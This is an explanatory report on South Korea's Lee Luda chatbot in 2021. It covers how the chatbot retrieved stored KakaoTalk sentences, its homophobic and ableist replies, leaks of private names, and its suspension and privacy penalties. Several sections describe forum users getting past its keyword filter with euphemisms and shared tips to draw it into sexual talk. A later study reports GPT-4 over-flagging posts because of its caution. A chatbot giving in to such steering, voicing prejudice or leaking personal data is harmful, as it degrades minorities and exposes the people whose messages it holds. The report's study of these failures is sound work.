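# The Lee Luda chatbot in 2021: sexual harassment by users, suspension and privacy penalties

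## What Lee Luda was and how it produced its replies

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and took it offline about three weeks later. During those weeks, users of online forums shared ways to draw it into sexual talk, and screenshots of its hateful remarks about minorities circulated. People who had used an older Scatter Lab app also learned that the company had built the chatbot from their private messages. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection regulator, penalised the company. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, this was the PIPC's first sanction against an AI firm for indiscriminate handling of personal data.

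Much of the trouble came from the source of Lee Luda's replies. Software selected each reply from a response database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had typed on KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app.

### The company and the persona

Scatter Lab's earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love, analysed private KakaoTalk conversations that users submitted. Science of Love, which dates from 2016, used them to estimate the affection between two partners, as Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) explains. The PIPC and the courts later considered whether the company could lawfully reuse those chats. The billions of messages Scatter Lab held were very valuable for building a chatbot. Yoon (2023), in *이루다Overview*, a talk at Hanyang University on Scatter Lab's technology, lists three things that make small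 talk hard for a chatbot: almost any message has many acceptable replies, the common sense behind a conversation is endless, and there is too little conversational data to learn from.

The company gave the persona a few personal details, such as a liking for fried chicken. In January 2021, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said the persona was female because the company was considering male and female chatbots and the female one was ready first (The Korea Herald, *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time*, 2021). Seven months later, in an interview with 채 (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021), he rejected the charge that misogynist men in their thirties had designed an obedient young woman. He said the developers were women in their twenties and thirties, including the product manager Choi Ye-ji. Neither answer explains why the persona was 20.

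People talked to Lee Luda for company; it did not perform tasks such as making bookings or looking things up. According to Yoon, Scatter Lab wanted a chatbot that would hold conversations of more than 20 turns with over a million people, and keep doing so for more than three years. Some users grew attached to it. Kim told 채 that the company received letters from them after the suspension, including one from a user whose birthday the chatbot had marked when the user's parents had not.

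Lee Luda gained users quickly. Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* gives figures of 320,000 users and 70 million chats, or roughly 220 chats per user. Yonhap reported more than 750,000 users within about three weeks of the launch, and Kim later gave a total of 820,000.

### From a user's message to a stored sentence

The system was built around a language model that Scatter Lab called Dialog-BERT. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder. It turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and engineers can train it so that related sentences have similar vectors. Scatter Lab trained its version only on conversations. Yoon shows why that mattered by comparing an encyclopedia entry on a sixteenth-century admiral with a KakaoTalk exchange about going out for rice cakes, which consists mostly of abbreviations, typing errors and typed laughter. A model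 trained only on encyclopedic text is poorly prepared for such messages.

The 2020 version of Dialog-BERT had about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), four times as many as the version of 2019. In Yoon's account, a reply came about in four steps:

1. The software took the user's latest message together with the turns before it, up to ten turns or 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Dialog-BERT converted this context into a vector.
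2. It compared that vector with the vectors of sentences in the response database and pulled out a shortlist of the closest. The measure was cosine similarity. For a context vector *c* and a sentence vector *r* this is *c·r* / (|*c*||*r*|), which approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction.
3. A further model scored each sentence on the shortlist as a reply to the whole context.
4. The chatbot sent the sentence with the best score.

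Lee Luda combined a rough search with a careful ranking for speed. Scatter Lab's *Poly-encoders* (2020), a set of seminar slides the company posted in February 2020, describes a method for scoring many candidate sentences quickly. The most accurate way to judge a reply is to feed the context and the candidate into a model together, so that the model can relate every word of one to every word of the other, but this is far too slow for a live service with a large stock of candidates. Encoding the two separately is faster, because the company can compute the vectors of all stored sentences in advance, but less accurate. A poly-encoder falls between these methods in speed and accuracy. It keeps several vectors for the context and gives the most weight to those most relevant to each candidate. According to Yoon, an improved poly-encoder made Lee Luda's final choice of reply.

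Scatter Lab also tuned the ranking with human judgements. People marked whether a reply made sense and whether it was specific to what came before, following a scheme that Google researchers had introduced in 2020. The scheme includes specificity because a reply like "haha, right" makes sense after nearly anything, and a chatbot that ranked on sense alone would send it too often.

The company restricted the database to messages from women in their twenties. According to Yoon, it also removed duplicates, poor sentences and sentences that clashed with the persona. Lee Luda's character therefore depended largely on which sentences the company kept.

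Suppose a user writes that she has just left the office, and then that it is pouring and she has no umbrella. The table shows four sentences from the database and their scores, all invented for this example.

| Stored sentence (invented) | Closeness to the context | Score as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Then just stay home today" | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| "Ugh, you'll get soaked, wait a bit" | 0.81 | 0.92 |
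| "I love the sound of rain" | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| "Did your exam go okay?" | 0.15 | not on the shortlist |

The search discards the sentence about the exam and keeps the three about rain. The first is the closest match, but the ranking model also uses the user's earlier message, which shows that she is already outside, so it ranks that sentence lower. The chatbot sends the second sentence, unaltered from what a woman typed years ago to a friend or a boyfriend about a different rain shower.

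### Retrieval or generation

Descriptions of how Lee Luda produced its replies differ. *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) attributes the chatbot's popularity to its "realistic dialogue generation". A companion paper by the same team, *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), links the rise of such agents to "generative language models". Such models compose an answer word by word, as ChatGPT does. The PIPC, however, found that the chatbot would "select and utter" one of the stored sentences, as Jo puts it in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

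Scatter Lab's own statements confirm that the PIPC was right. In a January 2021 blog post, quoted by Daum News at the time, the company described an algorithm that "finds the best responses depending on the context". Yoon classifies the 2020 chatbot as retrieval-based and Luda Gen 1, the 2.3-billion-parameter model that Scatter Lab introduced with version 2.0 in October 2022, as generative. The strongest evidence is how the company promoted version 2.0. Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that it would produce sentences in real time and that Scatter Lab had blocked it from uttering sentences written by humans. The company would have had little reason to announce this if the first version had already composed its own sentences. The looser wording in the two 2022 papers does little to weaken their findings, which concern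 users' behaviour.

Retrieval is, in principle, safer than generation. Yoon notes that developers can easily control a retrieval chatbot because it can only send sentences from its database and they can remove the bad ones, whereas a generative model may produce something nobody has seen before. But the replies are only as safe as the database, and one person checking 100 million sentences at one second each, without a break, would need more than three years.

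### What the real messages carried with them

Lee Luda's replies sounded human because people had written them. The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) reported that the depth and natural tone of the answers had impressed users, and Yonhap mentioned the acronyms and internet slang.

Lee Luda's prejudiced remarks also came from its database. Kim denied that the chatbot had picked them up from its users, as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, had done in 2016 when people taught it to post racist messages. He said in The Korea Herald that Lee Luda did not immediately feed users' conversations into its learning system. The design makes his denial plausible, because a user's messages formed part of the context and so affected which sentence came up, but the sentence itself was already in the database.

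An offensive reply had not necessarily been written as an insult. Kim gave 채 the example of "I don't like that person", which is harmless in most conversations and discriminatory in some. Scatter Lab had cut its data into single sentences, so a sentence could reappear in a very different conversation from the original. If a user asked about a minority and the ranking model chose a stored expression of dislike, the result was a hateful remark that perhaps nobody had ever made. The ranking model had also learned from private conversations which replies tend to follow which messages, so it could pick up prejudice from those pairings too.

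Scatter Lab maintained that a leak of personal details was impossible. In The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021), it said that its learning algorithms "only learn dialogue patterns" and that the database held only separate, anonymised sentences. Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, reported the further argument that the AI stored data as vector values. Most of this is beside the point, because users received sentences from the database as ordinary text, whatever the ranking model stored. Splitting up a conversation hides who was talking to whom, but it does not remove names from the sentences.

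Scatter Lab conceded, according to Yonhap, that its filtering algorithm had failed to remove all the names, and users reported seeing names and banks in their chats. Daum News reported that when a user asked the chatbot for its home address, it sent somebody else's. But Kim later told 채 that the company had stripped all letters and numbers from the database (presumably Latin letters, since removing Korean ones would have left no sentences), and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". His claim about the numbers is compatible with the PIPC's finding that Scatter Lab left names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used to train its algorithms, because those messages were a separate and much larger set. The leaks that users described would also still have been possible, because a Korean name contains neither Latin letters nor digits, and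 an address without its numbers still has a district and a street.

### The filters at launch

Kim wrote in January 2021 that experience with earlier services had made it quite obvious that people would behave unacceptably towards the chatbot. Scatter Lab's main precaution was to bar Lee Luda from using certain biased and violent keywords. It picked these out of conversations in a pilot with about 2,000 people, which ran for about six months before the launch. The Korea Herald reported that the chatbot would not accept certain problematic keywords and expressions, so the filtering seems to have covered users' messages as well as replies. Kim did not mention sexual words when describing the pilot to 채.

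He himself called the list "insufficient" because the forbidden words came from 2,000 people, while 820,000 went on to use the chatbot, many of them more inventive than the testers. A longer list would not have solved the problem either, because a keyword filter checks only words, and "I don't like that person" contains no word that anyone would ban. A user's request in innocent words would also pass the filter and still serve as context for the next reply. Kim acknowledged in January that filtering keywords could not prevent every inappropriate conversation, and said the company would use the hostile messages as training material. The first results were due by the end of March 2021, but the company suspended the service well before then. In 2022, Scatter Lab introduced a model for detecting abuse and a system of penalties for abusive users, both of which Lee's report on version 2.0 mentions.

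### DC Inside

Many users compared notes on DC Inside, a large and mostly anonymous South Korean forum site that Cho and colleagues liken to Reddit. Its single-topic boards are called galleries, and Lee Luda soon had one, where people posted screenshots of their chats. Cho and colleagues collected 639 of these posts from the first eight days of January 2021 and classed 62 of them, almost a tenth, as expressions of surprise at the chatbot, with titles such as "Is this really AI...?"

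## How forum users steered the chatbot into sexual talk

Users also showed off sexual conversations with Lee Luda on Arca Live, another South Korean forum site, possibly before anyone did so on DC Inside. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, which describes Arca Live as male-dominated, traces the controversy to a post there on 30 December 2020, a week after the launch. By 8 January there were enough such posts to cause a public row.

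The press was vague about where they appeared. The Korea Herald mentioned "several online community boards". Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, from 9 January, refers to "an online community" but credits one image to Arca Live's channel for the chatbot. The evidence for DC Inside is firmer, because Cho and colleagues collected hundreds of posts there.

Some posts were titled as instructions for making Lee Luda a "sex slave" and included screenshots of sexual conversations as proof. Other users asked how far the chatbot would go or requested instructions. Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) and Yonhap attributed the sexual conversations to "some male users". The posters were mostly anonymous, so the outlets presumably inferred that they were men from their posts and the forums' reputation.

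Many of the forum users may have been minors. Daum News' *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (2021) cites Scatter Lab's figures that about 85% of Lee Luda's users were teenagers and about 12% were in their twenties. However, those figures cover everyone who used the chatbot, and forum members may have been older.

### Getting past the filter

Users needed no technical skill to get past the chatbot's filter. Choi quotes a forum user who said that Lee Luda's banned keywords included sexual words and that people used euphemisms instead. Cho and colleagues also saw this in the Lee Luda Gallery. In one screenshot, the user wrote nothing explicitly harassing, the filter let the messages through, and the chatbot gave sexual replies.

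A suggestive message without a banned word passed the keyword filter and still influenced which reply the chatbot chose. Any sexual reply it sent also became part of the context, which would have made another more likely.

The chatbot's stored sentences probably helped users steer it into sexual talk. They came from Science of Love and so, as Oh points out, reflected how young women write to men they are romantically interested in. Many of the replies must have been affectionate. The amount of sexual talk in the data is unknown because Scatter Lab never disclosed it.

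### What the 639 screenshots show

The two 2022 papers by Cho and colleagues, both based on the same 639 posts, are the best evidence of what people on the DC Inside board were doing. In the paper on how users game the chatbot, Cho and colleagues labeled each post by the type of conversation and by the user's purpose. Annotators judged the type from the screenshot alone, mainly from the user's side of it. To judge the purpose, they also read the post's title.

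| Labelling | Category | Posts | Share | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Casual talk between friends | 178 | 27.9% | 0.609 |
| Type | Romantic conversation | 89 | 13.9% | 0.763 |
| Type | Sexual perversion or harassment | 89 | 13.9% | 0.808 |
| Type | Hate speech or societal issues | 61 | 9.5% | 0.561 |
| Type | Ice breaking | 55 | 8.6% | 0.827 |
| Type | Other | 167 | 26.1% | 0.475 |
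| Purpose | No test | 314 | 49.1% | 0.622 |
| Purpose | Technical test | 114 | 17.8% | 0.512 |
| Purpose | Test on societal issues | 72 | 11.3% | 0.762 |
| Purpose | Dating simulation or taming | 64 | 10.0% | 0.558 |
| Purpose | Test with hate speech or harassment | 54 | 8.5% | 0.547 |
| Purpose | Test for private information | 21 | 3.3% | 0.673 |

Every post appears once in each labelling, and many are labelled as both harassment and taming. Adding the 13.9% for harassment to the 10.0% for taming would therefore count those posts twice.

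The annotators classified a conversation as perversion or harassment if the user's messages were lewd. Definitions of harassment usually depend on whether the recipient wants the attention, but Cho and colleagues thought this was almost impossible to establish for an AI system. The chatbot's replies to degrading messages often read as if it enjoyed them, so a test based on its reactions would have classified some of the worst conversations as romance.

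"Taming" covers attempts to make the chatbot submissive or to get sexual or mental satisfaction by pushing the conversation in a particular direction. Annotators often relied on a post's title to classify it. For example, two of the published posts show sweet exchanges between a user and a chatbot girlfriend. One was titled "I love you", and the annotators did not consider it a test. The other's title mentioned hundreds of attempts at flirting, so they classed it as a dating simulation.

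Friendly and romantic conversations made up 41.8% of the posts, and almost half the posts involved no test. Users more often checked how well the software worked than tried to tame it. One post in seven involved sexual abuse, which is a lot for a board where fans gathered.

The agreement column gives Fleiss' kappa, κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the share of pairs of annotators who chose the same label and *P*ₑ is the share expected to do so by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Overall kappa was 0.648 for type and 0.604 for purpose, which Cho and colleagues call moderate. The annotators agreed much more closely on whether a conversation was lewd (0.808) than on whether its aim was taming (0.558), so the 13.9% figure for lewd conversations is more reliable than the 10.0% for taming.

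In the companion paper, Cho and colleagues labelled the same posts for how much users revealed about themselves and whether they were sincere. They classed 104 posts (16.3%) as double-faced because the user was warm to the chatbot in the conversation but negative or mocking about it in the post's title. Only 49 posts (7.7%) were both warm and sincere. Some of the friendliness described in the first paper was therefore a performance for other forum members. But the annotators agreed least on the double-faced label (kappa 0.452), and they could not determine sincerity in more than half of the posts.

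Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their sample comes from one small fan community over eight days and that users chose which screenshots to upload. This could bias the figures either way, because people may have posted their most shocking conversations or withheld them. The researchers also stopped collecting screenshots on 8 January, just as trolls began to arrive, so the figures exclude the board's worst period.

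When cleaning the data, the team dropped posts with several screenshots, as well as any screenshots too long to read easily. Taming usually took a long conversation, so these rules may have removed more examples of it than of anything else. None of the figures apply to Arca Live.

### Shared tips or a campaign

The posts show some users asking for instructions and others supplying them. Pulse, too, wrote of men "sharing tips". "Campaign" would be too strong a word, because it suggests that users were working together towards an agreed goal. They also shared tips on harmless matters. One user of the Lee Luda Gallery pestered the chatbot to raise the "intimacy level" that the service displayed, threatened to leave, got the increase and posted the result as a "Tip for you guys".

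Neither the press reports nor the academic papers describe an organiser, an agreed time or a plan to bring the service down. Users who wanted more sexual conversations had reason to want it to stay up. The arrival of trolls around 8 January looks more like a raid, but Cho and colleagues do not suggest that anyone directed it. By then the controversy was public enough to attract people on its own.

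### Steering a conversation and changing the model

Several reports describe the users as "training" Lee Luda. Daum News reported that their interactions fed the chatbot's machine learning system, and The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) says that a personalisation feature let users train it. These accounts blur the difference between steering a conversation, which affects only one user's replies, and changing the model, which affects everyone's, as happened with Tay.

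The evidence supports the view that users steered Lee Luda into sexual talk rather than training it to talk that way. Oh agrees with Kim that the chatbot was not learning directly from its users, and the service closed well before the first results of training on hostile messages were due.

Cho and colleagues found conversations in which the chatbot raised controversial subjects first, astonishing users who were not testing it. Other people could have caused this by corrupting the model, but prejudice already in the database would have had the same effect.

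The Diplomat's remark about personalisation is probably partly right. According to Oh, Lee Luda could recall details from earlier conversations, and the intimacy level depended on how close the conversation had been. A persistent user may therefore have been able to shape his own relationship with the chatbot over several days, but there is no sign that this affected its conversations with other users.

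The tips also worked for other users, probably in part because everyone was talking to the same fixed ranking model with the same stock of sentences.

### Scatter Lab's reply

Kim answered the public's questions on the company's blog on 8 January. He wrote that the abuse was predictable and that it made "no big difference" whether the user or the AI was male or female, The Korea Herald reported. He said Scatter Lab was adding keywords to its list as it found gaps. He told Choi's newspaper that, in the longer term, human labellers would mark which remarks were acceptable, a step he believed Tay had lacked. He was confident this would help Lee Luda understand bad words as bad instead of blindly repeating them, according to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*.

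This plan was reasonable for insults but not well suited to the forum users' methods. Their messages often contained no bad words to label, so to refuse them, the chatbot would have had to work out what the user wanted from a series of innocent-looking remarks.

### Testing whether a model can recognise the intent

Four years later, the team behind the two screenshot studies tried to measure how hard that is. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turned the DC Inside posts into a test for language models. They discarded 30 posts on which the original annotators had not agreed, converted the other 609 screenshots into text, and paid a worker to correct the errors. They then gave GPT-4 the title and the conversation, without worked examples, and asked it to choose among the six types or the six purposes and explain its choice.

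GPT-4 chose the right type of conversation in 52.1% of cases and the right purpose in 38.1%. The second figure is above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six options, but below the 49% that a program would have scored by always answering "no test", the label on 300 of the 609 posts. GPT-4 scored below 49% mainly because it labelled posts as tests when they were not. Choi and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's built-in safety measures and warn that such caution could interfere with ordinary conversation.

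They are more positive about GPT-4's ability to spot taming, reporting an accuracy of 86%. That figure also overstates the model's ability, because only 59 of the posts were taming and a program that never gave that answer would have been right about 90% of the time. The F1 score is more informative. It is 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), where *p* is the share of posts the model labelled as taming that really were, and *r* is the share of actual taming posts that it caught. GPT-4 scored 0.52 out of 1, its best result for any purpose, but a filter with that score would still either miss many cases or wrongly accuse many users.

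Some of the errors came from the test itself, because two of its options overlapped. The prompt described the first as revealing abnormal sexual desires or sexually harassing, and the second as sexually objectifying and taming the other side. Most lewd conversations would fit both. The human annotators had a detailed guide for such cases, which they had revised over four rounds, but they still disagreed fairly often. GPT-4 also struggled with Korean slang and political references.

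Choi and colleagues tested only GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so their figures are a poor guide to how current models would do. They do show that recognising these users' intentions was difficult for a far more capable system than anything Scatter Lab had in 2021. When the company relaunched the chatbot in 2022, it added an abuse-detection model that checked users' messages for sexual content, aggression and bias, according to Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*.

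### Whether anyone can harass a chatbot

Much of the criticism of Kim's reply concerned responsibility. Lee Jae-woong, who founded the web portal Daum, wrote on 9 January that the company was a bigger problem than the users who abused its product, though he was thinking mainly of the chatbot's remarks about lesbians. Oh calls the reply of 8 January defensive and objects that Scatter Lab did not change the conversation algorithm until users complained about hate speech. Kim said the company was adding keywords, but this hardly answers the objection, because if he had fully expected the abuse, he had also had time to prepare for it.

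Oh's main objection is to the persona. Choi Ye-ji, the product manager, said in a broadcast interview that the mostly female team thought it would be better at creating a female character, and that the company was targeting teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Oh finds this explanation insufficient and notes that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men. In Oh's view, the company built a young female persona from messages to boyfriends, released it into an online culture that was already hostile to women, and then treated the outcome as a technical fault. Scatter Lab's 2022 ethics checklist has one sentence on sexual harassment, in which the company promises to keep reflecting on the issue but does not commit to any particular change.

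Members of Arca Live argued about whether harassing a chatbot could be wrong. Oh summarises the dispute from a 2022 article by Sohn in the journal *Gender and Culture*. Some members held that a chatbot is an algorithm with no life of its own, so human laws cannot apply to it. Others thought that anything with a degree of intelligence should have the same dignity and rights as a person. The first group had a much stronger case about Lee Luda, because it picked stored sentences by their similarity to the conversation, and there is no reason to think that such a program can suffer.

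The posts may still have harmed people. The Diplomat reported that many South Koreans could not separate the attempts to turn Lee Luda into a sex slave from the treatment of actual women. The country had recently learned of the "Nth Room" case, in which men used chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram to blackmail women and girls and trade sexually exploitative videos of them. Oh sees the how-to guides as a product of the same online culture. Oh also cites a 2019 UNESCO report by West, Kraut and Chew, which criticised voice assistants with female personas for deflecting or apologising in response to sexual abuse, because this makes women seem tolerant of it. Lee Luda's replies were often worse because they encouraged the user.

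This is a plausible argument about norms, but nobody in the debate had measured whether abusing a chatbot changes how men treat women. The argument does count against Kim's claim that the sexes of the user and the AI make little difference, because the posters used degrading names for women and shared fantasies about a young woman's submission. Scatter Lab had not released a male chatbot, so it is unknown whether one would have attracted anything similar.

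The harassment also had a more direct connection to real women. A user who coaxed an intimate reply out of Lee Luda may well have been reading what a woman had once written to her boyfriend, and he could then post it on a forum for strangers to laugh at. She had an interest in how her messages were used, whether or not a chatbot can itself be wronged.

The legal debate hardly touched on the sexual conversations. Kim Borami, the lawyer Yonhap consulted, discussed only whether Scatter Lab had valid consent to use people's data. The title of an article by 채 (2021), *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, shows that the authorities had the same priority.

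## Hateful remarks, public backlash and the suspension

The news media barely covered Lee Luda until the sexual posts became a story. For *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Case and Its Implications* (2021), Choi and Hong of ETRI, a government-funded research institute, collected articles about the chatbot from the news portal Naver. They found six published between June 2020, when the pilot began, and 7 January 2021, and 340 published in the next five days.

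### From the first reports to the shutdown

The first reports of sexual harassment appeared on Friday 8 January. Kim answered the same day on the company's blog, promised improvements and kept the service running. On Saturday Lee Jae-woong, the founder of Daum, called for the chatbot's suspension and posted a screenshot in which it expressed disgust at lesbians.

Complaints about private data joined the other two on Sunday. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that Science of Love users were protesting that their conversations had leaked. Scatter Lab apologised to them for not explaining clearly how it would use the data. By then, people were also using a hashtag to demand an end to the service.

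On Monday 11 January the PIPC announced that it had begun looking into the company, and Science of Love users were preparing a lawsuit. That afternoon a Scatter Lab official met reporters at the company's office and asked them to excuse the delay in its statement, which the company was reviewing with outside lawyers, according to Hwang's *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*. Later that afternoon the company announced a temporary suspension in the statement.

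Sources differ by a day on when Lee Luda went offline. Yonhap and The Korea Times give Monday 11 January. Choi and Hong say that the company announced the suspension on Monday and carried it out on Tuesday the 12th, and 채 also gives the 12th. The later date is more likely, because Pulse's report of Monday's statement described the suspension as still to come.

### What the chatbot said

The press repeatedly quoted the same few screenshots. The remarks in the table come from Choi, Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* and TNW's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021).

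| Subject | What the user had asked | Reply, in translation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbians | Why the chatbot was sensitive about them and disliked them | "I really hate that" | Choi |
| Transgender people | About them (wording unknown) | "Yuck, I really hate them" | TNW |
| Black people | About them (wording unknown) | "They look creepy" | Bu |
| Disabled people | "What if someone is disabled?" | "They have no choice but to die" | Bu |
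| Subway seats for pregnant women | Unknown | "disgusting" | Bu |

In the first four cases, the user mentioned a group and the chatbot insulted it. The question about lesbians was leading because it assumed the chatbot disliked them, though it may have followed an earlier hostile reply. As far as the reports show, the others did not ask for abuse. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021) says that some users encouraged the chatbot to make discriminatory comments. People probably did try to provoke such comments once the first screenshots had spread, but a neutral question seems to have been enough to produce them.

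None of the remarks quoted in the press is known to have been unprompted. The evidence that Lee Luda sometimes raised such subjects unprompted comes from screenshots that Cho and colleagues collected. TNW also reports that the chatbot used a racial slur for Black people, but does not give the message that preceded it.

The chatbot's remark about disability has been reported in two versions. In an Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post, the chatbot says that it would "rather die" than live with a disability, whereas Bu's version is about other people. Both could be translations of the same reply, because Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. Either would be offensive, but only Bu's version comes close to saying that disabled people should die.

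### Who wanted the service stopped

Lee Jae-woong objected that Scatter Lab had released a product that fell below what society had agreed to accept. He thought the company should have filtered out discrimination and corrected any bias in its training data before the launch. In a second post, on 10 January, he proposed that the company suspend the service and resume it once the chatbot could pass minimum tests for discrimination and hate. He also used the case to argue for an anti-discrimination bill by the lawmaker Jang Hye-young, which he hoped would cover chatbots, AI job interviews and AI-selected news.

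The Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, a non-governmental group, called for a suspension on the 11th. It said the company had launched the chatbot without following AI ethics guidelines or cleaning its data properly, as Lim reported in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy*. It also criticised users, calling sexual harassment of the chatbot an ethical problem even if it was not a legal one. The association's head, Jeon Chang-bae, told The Korea Herald that Scatter Lab should have built a separate AI to screen its language data, but added that technical limits made this impossible for the time being. If he was right about the limits, the company would have had to either use a much smaller database that people could check or not launch the chatbot.

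The chatbot's best-known defender was Namgung Hoon, chief executive of the games company Kakao Games. He wrote on Facebook that Lee Luda had done nothing wrong by reflecting young people's prejudices, and that he feared irrelevant regulation of a fledgling industry. Lee Jae-woong agreed that AI reflects the society it comes from. They disagreed about whether that excuses the company, and the chatbot's design supports Lee Jae-woong's view that it does not. Scatter Lab had chosen which sentences went into the database and had already removed some that didn't fit the persona, so it could hardly claim that the rest simply reflected society.

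### What Scatter Lab apologised for

Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports Scatter Lab's statement of 11 January, in which the company apologised for the chatbot's discriminatory remarks against minorities. The apology confirms that the chatbot made such remarks, even if individual screenshots were fakes. Scatter Lab said it had filtered hateful expressions as soon as it found them during the pilot, had already dealt with the cases known earlier, and was adding newly discovered expressions to the filter.

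The company conceded much less about private data. It regretted that Science of Love users had not clearly understood how it would use their messages, but maintained that its privacy policy covered the use and that no identifying information had leaked. According to Bu, it did not address the sexual conversations. Its apology for insulting marginalised people and minorities also included the awkward hope that AI would one day become a warm companion to them.

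The company promised an internal inquiry and better security training in an email that 채 quoted on 14 January. On 15 January it said it would destroy the response database and the dialogue model. Koo reported that it would do so only after the authorities had finished their investigations.

### Which complaint ended the service

Most accounts attribute the suspension to the chatbot's hateful remarks. The Korea Times describes it as a response to complaints about them, and Kim and Kim (2021), in *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, call hate speech against LGBT people the primary reason. The headline of Lee's *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe* (2021) links the shutdown to the privacy investigation. Similarly, in Choi and Hong's chronology, the company gave in when the privacy allegations enlarged a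 dispute that was already under way.

The sexual abuse was the weakest of the three causes of the suspension. When it was the only complaint, Kim kept the service open and planned to improve it by the end of March. But the abuse drew reporters, and without them the screenshots of Luda's remarks about lesbians might have stayed on the forums.

The effects of the hateful remarks and the data complaint are harder to separate. The remarks were in the news on Saturday and the company took no drastic action until Monday, but a small startup's inaction over a weekend is weak evidence that it meant to wait out the criticism. By Monday afternoon it also faced a regulator, a likely lawsuit and a conversation with its lawyers. The remarks probably made some kind of suspension hard to avoid, while the data complaint helps explain why it came that day. The complaint also better explains the decision to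 destroy the database and the model, since a company worried only about hateful remarks could have kept filtering them.

### What the news coverage dwelt on

Choi and Hong's study allows a rough check. Their search returned 1,553 articles published up to 9 February 2021. They kept the 963 that Naver hosted in a uniform format, then dropped duplicates, news round-ups and very short items, which left 849. They sorted these with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The probability of word *w* in article *d* is the sum, over all topics *k*, of *p*(*w*|*k*) × *p*(*k*|*d*). The software estimates which topics best account for the words in the articles. The researchers then named the 16 topics and assigned each article to its most probable one.

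The table combines those topics into broader subjects, mostly following Choi and Hong's own groupings. It leaves out the six articles from before 8 January.

| Subject | 8–12 January | 13–15 January | 16 January–9 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment of the chatbot | 61 (17.9%) | no separate topic | no separate topic |
| Hateful remarks and AI ethics | 81 (23.8%) | 103 (40.2%) | 87 (35.2%) |
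| Private data | 112 (32.9%) | 140 (54.7%) | 146 (59.1%) |
| The suspension itself | 86 (25.3%) | no separate topic | no separate topic |
| Disputes between men and women | no separate topic | 13 (5.1%) | 14 (5.7%) |
| All articles | 340 | 256 | 247 |

Private data was already the largest subject of coverage in the first five days, and it took up more than half of the coverage after the shutdown. Sexual harassment, which had started the story, was no longer a separate topic.

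The figures don't show what caused the suspension. The first period runs through 12 January, so it includes articles written after the announcement, and an article about all three complaints is counted under only one. Choi and Hong give three sample headlines for the suspension topic. All three mention hate, one also mentions leaked information, and none mentions sexual harassment. The second-period count for hateful remarks and ethics is somewhat inflated, because 26 of the 103 articles concern rules against hate speech that Kakao, the company behind KakaoTalk, published on 13 January.

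### After the Nth Room

Timing explains much of the early interest in the sexual posts. The Nth Room chat rooms had come to light in 2019, and women had been protesting in large numbers against hidden-camera pornography since 2018. In *My Body is Not Your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, Cha, Jang and colleagues argue that men in male-dominated online communities collectively make an image obscene by sharing and responding to it, rather than the image being obscene in itself.

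The posts about Lee Luda followed a similar pattern, with a degrading title, a screenshot as a trophy and an audience asking how to get the same result. Unlike the perpetrators in the first case, the forum users had coerced nobody. But anyone who had followed that case for a year could easily see the posts as practice for such abuse, or as the same contempt directed at a safer target.

Men and women were already divided on such matters. Cha and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that 78.9% of men in their twenties thought feminism stood for female supremacy rather than equality, and name DC Inside among the communities behind the backlash against feminism. When critics condemned the men who had sexualised Lee Luda, others responded with petitions to punish writers of RPS, fan fiction that puts real male pop idols, many of them minors, into sexual stories. This quarrel, which had little to do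 with the chatbot, makes up Choi and Hong's small topic on disputes between men and women. A petition against deepfake pornography of actresses began at about the same time and, according to DW, had passed 375,000 signatures by 22 January.

### The human rights petition

On 3 February, five civic groups took the case to the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that investigates rights violations and advises the government. They included Lawyers for a Democratic Society and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda* (Ock, 2021) reported that the groups wanted the commission to investigate and to recommend compensation for people whose data the company had used without consent.

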